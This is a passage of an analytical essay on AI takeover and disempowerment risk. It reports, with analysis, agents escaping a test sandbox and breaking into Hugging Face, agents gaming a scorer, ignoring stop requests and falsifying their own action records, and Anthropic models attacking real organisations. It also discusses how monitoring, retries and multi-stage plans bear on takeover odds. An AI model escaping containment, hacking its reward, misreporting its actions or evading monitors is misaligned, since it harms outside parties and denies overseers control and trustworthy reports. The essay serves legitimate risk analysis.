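METR had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, and the earlier chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months.

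At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 57 hours by November. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, the 80 percent horizon would be about 10 hours. Both figures are projections from an uncertain starting point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an extrapolation from a different capability index that had already put the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September.

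Two reanalyses help show which parts of METR's work are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend may have made progress look easier than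 it was, but recent models have kept improving in the harder range.

### Real work is messier

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check most of the results. Naam compares the extrapolation of 26.7 hours with what OpenAI and Google reported about agents doing real research inside the companies. His central estimate of the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI is only about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. The extrapolation is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

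OpenAI's October figures give a similar result. On a curve like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's agents' success rates on tasks of two to four and four to eight hours, the success rate is 50 percent for tasks of a little over two hours and 80 percent for tasks of about 16 minutes. The rate changes so slowly with length because real tasks can be hard for other reasons, such as vague instructions. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible. If one task in five had no solution, even a perfect agent would succeed on at most 80 percent.

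The difference is still large enough to matter, and METR expects some of it. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

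A takeover would involve both tasks with quick feedback and messier work. A break-in resembles METR's tasks because the intruder soon learns whether it has worked. Keeping human allies loyal for months or judging whether an official has become suspicious is much closer to the messy work that agents do badly.

### Errors that agents can repair

The compounding table leaves out error correction, but agents often notice their own mistakes, and fixing them can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 percent of its steps, then finds and fixes nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1 percent of its steps then contain an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37 to 90 percent.

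How much this helps depends on the kind of error. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested recovered well when a tool failed, because a failed tool usually returns an error message. But they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they would miss many mistakes that produce no message. The research agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues also repaired crashed machines but not weak experiments.

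During a takeover, an AI could easily notice and restart a program that crashed on a stolen computer, but it would get no automatic warning if a person quietly began to suspect it. Compounding errors are therefore a weak reason to think AI cannot do long technical jobs, but a better reason to doubt that it could keep a secret campaign going against alert opponents.

### When one success is enough

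Skorburg's argument depends on failure having serious consequences. An attacker that can fail with little consequence and try again needs only one success, so pass@4 measures its chances better than pass^4. If an attack works 2 percent of the time, at least one of 100 independent tries will succeed about 87 percent of the time. Software can make those tries quickly, and many agents can make them at once, as a large group of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked outside systems that summer.

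Repeated attempts may not be independent, however. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating an attack 100 times is useless if the agent lacks the skill to carry it out or the target lacks the flaw it exploits. An attacker could look for the flaw in 100 different targets, which suits a criminal with no specific victim in mind but not an AI that needs to control one particular system.

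Failures also warn defenders. Suppose each failed try has some chance of alerting people who then shut the attacker out for good:

| Chance that a failure alerts the defenders | Chance of a success within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% |

Monitoring can therefore help a great deal even if it misses most failed attacks. The table also shows how much Skorburg's argument depends on defenders watching for attacks, because even an unreliable attacker will probably succeed if nobody is watching.

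A takeover would require more than a single break-in. If a plan had ten stages and the AI had an 87 percent chance of getting through each one within 100 tries, the whole plan would work about 24 percent of the time. Some stages would allow only one attempt, because people would remember a plot they had discovered. Unreliability is therefore a much greater obstacle to seizing and keeping power than to causing damage, though a real chance anywhere near 24 percent would be alarming.

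### Unreliable systems can still do harm

An AI agent can do damage without planning to. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. Both systems had seemed capable before their release. Neither was trying to gain power, and better reliability would have prevented the harm.

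A low error rate is less reassuring when a system does many tasks. An agent that makes a catastrophic mistake in one task out of 100,000 would make about ten a day if it did a million tasks a day. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and a few hundred test tasks could not confirm that a system meets that standard. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can conceal rare disasters.

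Unreliability might ruin a hostile plan, but it also weakens the training that is supposed to prevent one. A model that obeys a safety rule 999 times in 1,000 will break it regularly if thousands of copies are at work. Making agents more reliable would not necessarily make them safe, because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user did not intend. If developers made agents dependable without making them better aligned, they would remove the protection that Skorburg describes.

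### How fast the gap is closing

Reliability has improved by some measures. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. The share of failures fell by a fifth, but more than a quarter of the work still went wrong.

METR has found very similar trends for the 50 and 80 percent horizons, and it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow similar trends. If they do, the ratio between horizons will stay the same, and agents will become dependable at a given task some time after they can first do it. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80 percent horizon, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, agents that can do a task half the time would be able to do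 it 80 percent of the time about ten months later.

The wait for 99 percent reliability is longer. On the curve METR uses, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length of a task doubles. GPT-5's odds were 4 to 1 at 25 minutes and 1 to 1 at 2 hours 17 minutes, so they would be 99 to 1 only for tasks of about half a minute. That is a little over eight doublings below its 50 percent horizon, so at the same pace the delay would be about two years and nine months. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The calculation is therefore only an illustration, but it suggests that unreliability would delay a dangerous ability by years rather than decades.

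Progress on real work may be slower. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much less between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so he thinks the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. But four months is a short period, and researchers may have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved. If growth stays this slow for another year or two while scores on clean tasks keep rising, Skorburg's protection will last much longer than the calculation suggests.

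Skorburg does not expect the gap to last. He thinks most ways of making AI reliable will involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do, much as Waymo first chose streets that suited its cars. A firm might standardise forms, remove unusual cases and split jobs into steps that an agent rarely gets wrong. The agent's success rate would then rise even if the model stayed the same, and the firm would find it harder to do without the agent. Skorburg worries more about this slow rebuilding than about an AI rebellion.

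## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

Agents can do a lot of damage while failing at a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents were working on problems that had no solution. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Both sides of the takeover dispute cite these incidents.

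### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI restarted these tests on 7 July and ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, intending each to work alone. It had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of its models so that it could measure their full ability. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

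The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files through it by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Other agents later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

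One coordinating agent assigned hundreds of tasks. Agents specialised, passed on their notes before their time ran out, and began signing messages after one accidentally impersonated another. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, but Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Tests of single agents may therefore understate what large groups can do.

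### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, and locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Most of the agents had stopped by then, probably because an unrelated process had ended their runs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack of more than 17,000 recorded events by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose system it was.

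OpenAI learned of the attack only after an alert on 19 July. It made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp its significance |
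| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over an internal service, which had crashed the day before | They repaired the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious use of internal credentials | They began stopping the tests and investigating |

Alarms help only if defenders act on them. OpenAI's tests continued after the alarm on 27 June and resumed two days after the alarm on 5 July. The company had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

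### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out the hidden text without using the required flaw. But they had read the published paper about the test and acted as if the scorer would also check their method. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

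Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons. Ninety-seven were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, which fits the modest claim that access is useful for many goals. Twenty-one were helping other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

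In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was building, over 90 percent joined it. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

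Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small experiments. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and very rarely about deceiving people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a false record can still mislead a human investigator.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training. The scale of the attack is therefore better established than the agents' reasons for joining it.

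### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, after checking about 141,000 records of its own tests. The company found a fourth incident in August, and a search of 481 million records then turned up no others as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

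Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the test software kept it from quitting. The model then broke into other people's machines, though it tried to quit seven more times.

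Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently attacked real targets while believing that the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models were reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also thinks they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that it had been too confident in inferring its models' beliefs from what they wrote.

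In other respects these incidents were milder than OpenAI's. Each run involved one model working alone on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### Bad engineering and misaligned behaviour

LeCun, Jordan and the security researcher Alan Woodward see the incidents as bad engineering, with agents doing what people had asked. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly called the Hugging Face attack more a story about containment than about an attacker, and thought the same lessons could be drawn from Anthropic's disclosure. A lot of evidence supports this view. The companies told models to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks, removed safeguards and failed to isolate the models properly. When OpenAI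 later tested a model with the instructions and software used with it in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept that they made engineering mistakes, but they also found misaligned behaviour. OpenAI identified four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that OpenAI may have botched the test environment, but argues that this is no reason to play down the misalignment. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

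The claim that agents did what people asked is only partly true of the Hugging Face attack. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and said that it would fail if it used another method. The agents put great effort into getting around that rule, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

The two readings are compatible. If a dog gets out through an open gate and bites a neighbour, the owner should have shut the gate, but the dog is still prone to biting. Nothing in these incidents suggests that the models wanted to rule anybody, which is consistent with Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no urge to dominate. But a system without that urge can still override limits people have set if it keeps pursuing a goal when a limit is in the way, as MIRI's argument about power-seeking assumes it will.

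If poor test environments are the whole problem, the behaviour should disappear when engineers build the environment properly or tell the model clearly what it may not do. If training has also given the models a tendency to push past limits, some of the behaviour should remain.

### What happens after a clear prohibition

Anthropic tested the effect of clearer instructions by replaying parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with small changes and recording what the model did next:

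| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Evidence that the company was real and years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| A firm note in the instructions forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

These results support the engineering reading. Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so further proof made little difference, but a clear prohibition stopped it. The original instructions had not specified which systems were off limits. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

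The other models were harder to stop. Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm when it had stronger hints that its surroundings were real, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by luck, since it stopped in only about 5 percent of replays from the same point. OpenAI's agents broke a clear rule about which flaw to use. However, that rule concerned how to pass a test, and an explicit ban on touching other companies' computers might have worked better.

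A faulty barrier cannot explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 was again running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the case does not show how the public version would behave.

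Anthropic also built simulated tasks to compare its models. In one set, based on ordinary software work, a model could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 percent of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

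Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked it in 38 percent of runs. OpenAI likewise found that a training run that contributed to its research model had rewarded complex cheating, and that such cheating became more common during the run.

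This evidence partly reconciles the two readings. Badly designed training tasks can teach a model to bypass limits, and a badly designed test environment then lets it do so. Both are engineering failures, as Jordan would say, but repairing the test environment does not remove what the model has learned. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

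Even if agents attacked a hundred times less often, some attacks would still happen with enough agents at work. Monitors might catch most of them, but developers would need to run the monitors during internal tests as well as in products.

### How often models break rules

Break-ins are rare and extreme, but milder rule-breaking is common enough to measure. Anthropic searched training episodes from five models for cases where a model recognised a rule, justified breaking it and then broke it. Late in training, this happened in 2.0 to 2.7 percent of episodes. Mythos 5's most common justification was that the tests would not check for the violation.

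Rates in the simulated tasks varied much more. Of the eight production models, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in the software tasks most often, in 70 percent of runs. Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried, so rule-breaking does not simply increase with ability. Developers' choices probably account for much of the difference, which supports the view that people can steer AI. But a good result on one test does not reliably predict a good result on another. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise, where Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12 percent.

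The rule-breaking in training was far less serious than breaking into a company, and Anthropic does not know how closely the two kinds of behaviour are related. Simulated tasks also cannot show how often models break rules in ordinary work, or in situations nobody thought to test.

Low rates are reassuring only if testers can see what a model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is getting harder, much as Pachocki had warned in September.

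### METR's review of Anthropic's models

If models sometimes push past limits and monitors sometimes miss it, something else must explain why the damage has been small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, partly because the models were unlikely to be very capable of doing harm unnoticed. It also warned that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

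METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

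The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. METR takes loss of control seriously and had seen evidence that the public had not, so its agreement strongly supports the view that AI is still too limited to cause a catastrophe by itself. The Hugging Face attack fits that view. Hundreds of agents did real damage, but they pursued a mistaken theory about their scorer for days, and the company they attacked expelled those still active.

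The same judgement supports a forecast much less strongly. If a model is safe because its developers aligned it well, a stronger model trained the same way may be safe too. But if it is safe mainly because it lacks certain abilities, each improvement in those abilities makes it less safe unless alignment or safeguards also improve. Developers are trying to make agents better at long, independent work, and many of the skills this requires would also help an agent act against their wishes.

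A second review suggests that some of the margin may already be gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Both reviews cover July's models, and the companies have since released stronger ones.

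Alignment and safeguards may improve quickly enough to make up for this. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the company's tests, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring and paused some training to strengthen its defences. Sceptics could cite such improvements as evidence that AI will remain safe, but they would have to show that the improvements are keeping pace with what the models can do. They cannot show this by pointing to the limits that reassured METR about July's models.

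## How much decision-making has passed to AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, would come from people willingly handing authority to AI, so even a model that never breaks a rule could contribute to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have handed over little of that authority so far, and they point to doctors who let AI write up their notes but seldom ask it for a diagnosis. Testing their view requires looking at who actually decides when a person and a machine both take part.

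### Advice, review and AI deciding alone

AI can advise a person who then decides, as when a doctor asks a chatbot which diseases fit a set of symptoms. It can make a decision that stands unless a human reviewer overrules it. Or it can decide alone, as a Waymo car does when it brakes.

Human review can disappear without anyone changing the rules. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to assess claims, and an official must approve each result. At first the official checks 40 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. The official agrees with the program 98 percent of the time, so the manager raises the load to 400 claims a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Approving a result takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation. After a few years, most of the staff have never assessed a claim without the program, and it decides nearly every claim even though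 the rules still require an official to do so.

The manager misread the 98 percent figure, which could mean either that the program is nearly always right or that the official nearly always defers to it. The office could find out which by planting claims with known errors and counting how many the official catches.

### What the figures on use measure

Most organisations still use AI lightly or not at all. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16 percent of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter, and 53 percent used it at least a few times a year. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent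 of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

These figures fit the view that institutions adopt AI slowly, but they measure how many people and businesses use AI, not how much authority they give it. An employee who has a chatbot tidy up emails every morning counts as a daily user but has handed over no important decisions. A company that lets a program reject most job applicants counts as one business using AI, although the program may determine thousands of people's job prospects. The company's recruiters might say they rarely use AI, because the program rejects applicants before recruiters see their applications. The surveys can therefore overstate or understate how many decisions have passed to AI.

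Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of how much decision-making has passed to AI, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and its role in court cases and policy. Usage figures don't measure any of these, so the best evidence comes from particular cases.

### Automated debts in Australia

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with their tax records, and officials investigated discrepancies. From 2015 the government automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme used a simple calculation rather than modern AI, but it shows what can happen when an agency removes human checks.

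The program took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the method failed for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months unemployed would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported no income. They then had to disprove the resulting debt, often with payslips that were years old. Officials had handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated scheme at its height sent about 20,000 notices a week.

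In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and it later promised refunds. A judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission afterwards called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

People did take this decision back, but only after more than four years. A lawyer could explain the program's mistake to a judge in a few sentences, an advantage people might lack against a modern AI system. A model that weighs thousands of details about each claimant would be much harder to challenge.

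### The strike on a school in Minab

In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

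The intelligence failure is clear. US databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Torpey (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that one analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and the command running the war had reduced its own team from ten people to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the site before the launch.

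There is also strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles. US officials confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. A United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

People disagree about how much AI contributed. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said some users relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*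 cites sources who blame people and notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

Accounts of the role of Claude, the Anthropic model used within Maven, also conflict. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the model did not draw up target lists.

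Nobody outside the US government knows who approved this strike or how long they spent on it. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, people were formally reviewing what Maven recommended, just as the official in the benefits office approved every result. But work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small".

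Armies made such mistakes before they had Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites an American strike in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can make them happen faster if it merely copies current practice. If planners misidentified one target in 200, they would hit a wrong one every four days at 50 targets a day, and five a day at 1,000 targets a day.

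Speed can also protect people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Earlier warning of a missile gives a pilot more time to decide what to do. But when targets arrive faster, officers have less time for each one unless commanders add reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

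After the strike, Palantir added features that search the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and these features have reportedly caught some already. They may well save lives, but they also mean that the software now does some of the checking of its own recommendations.

AI can have a large influence even when it only advises. *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes an intelligence analysis that a person wrote using false claims from an AI model. According to Torpey, a chatbot had invented the claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. Although the chatbot had no authority over anyone, its error gained authority when an analyst passed it on.

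### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

In an experiment, unlike in accounts of a war, the researchers know which advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each scan, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

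| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate after a wrong AI suggestion than after a correct one, and the most experienced were 37 points less accurate. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help that correct ones gave. The study was also small, and a product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases would not stay in use for long. However, reviewers might be even less alert if errors were rare.

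If a program is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers correct a fifth of its errors, about the rate the inexperienced radiologists managed, 4 percent of the final decisions are still wrong. If reviewers do as well as the very experienced radiologists, about 2.7 percent are wrong. Review is worth having at either rate, but it is no guarantee, because more than half of the program's errors remain.

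The Swedish screening trial shows that people and AI can also do better together than people do alone, since the radiologists who used AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The hospitals there kept trained radiologists and researchers measured the results, but trained experts and such measurements could both become rarer. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it can do the work. Fewer people would then become experienced reviewers, who are the best at resisting wrong advice.

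Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people still make most important decisions. Their claim is less convincing where a system produces decisions faster than people can examine them, because a rule that keeps a person in charge is then weak evidence that the person actually decides.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues base their warning on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. That need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

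A state needs workers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy. Even a dictator needs police officers, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd or can let the government fall. If machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their people.

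The economy has a similar loop. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. About 60 percent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, much less of that income would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want unless people received an income in some other way.

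Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI's profits to pay everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes. They see the same problem with regulating AI's influence on culture, because a state that can decide what AI may say to people could use that power for its own ends.

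In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people grow richer but have less and less say over how society uses its resources. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. So people can keep political rights when their work is no longer needed. But Norway still needs people to run its ministries, courts and army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether rights would survive if almost nobody's work were needed.

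### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that need not involve any crisis, while the philosopher Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), describes a slow path to a crisis. Kasirzadeh calls a risk "decisive" if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, as a takeover by a superintelligence might. A risk is "accumulative" if many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

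For example, false news might erode trust in elections while cyberattacks weaken banks and surveillance silences critics. A financial crisis that the country would otherwise have survived might then bring down its government, and the damage could spread to countries that depend on it. No single AI system would have caused the collapse, and none would need to be superintelligent.

On this account, present harms are part of the extreme risk, so people who worry about disinformation and those who worry about extinction may be working on the same problem. But societies repair damage and learn from it. Australia stopped its debt scheme, and banks that survive a cyberattack usually improve their defences. Harms build up only if they arrive faster than people can repair them, and the theory needs evidence that they do.

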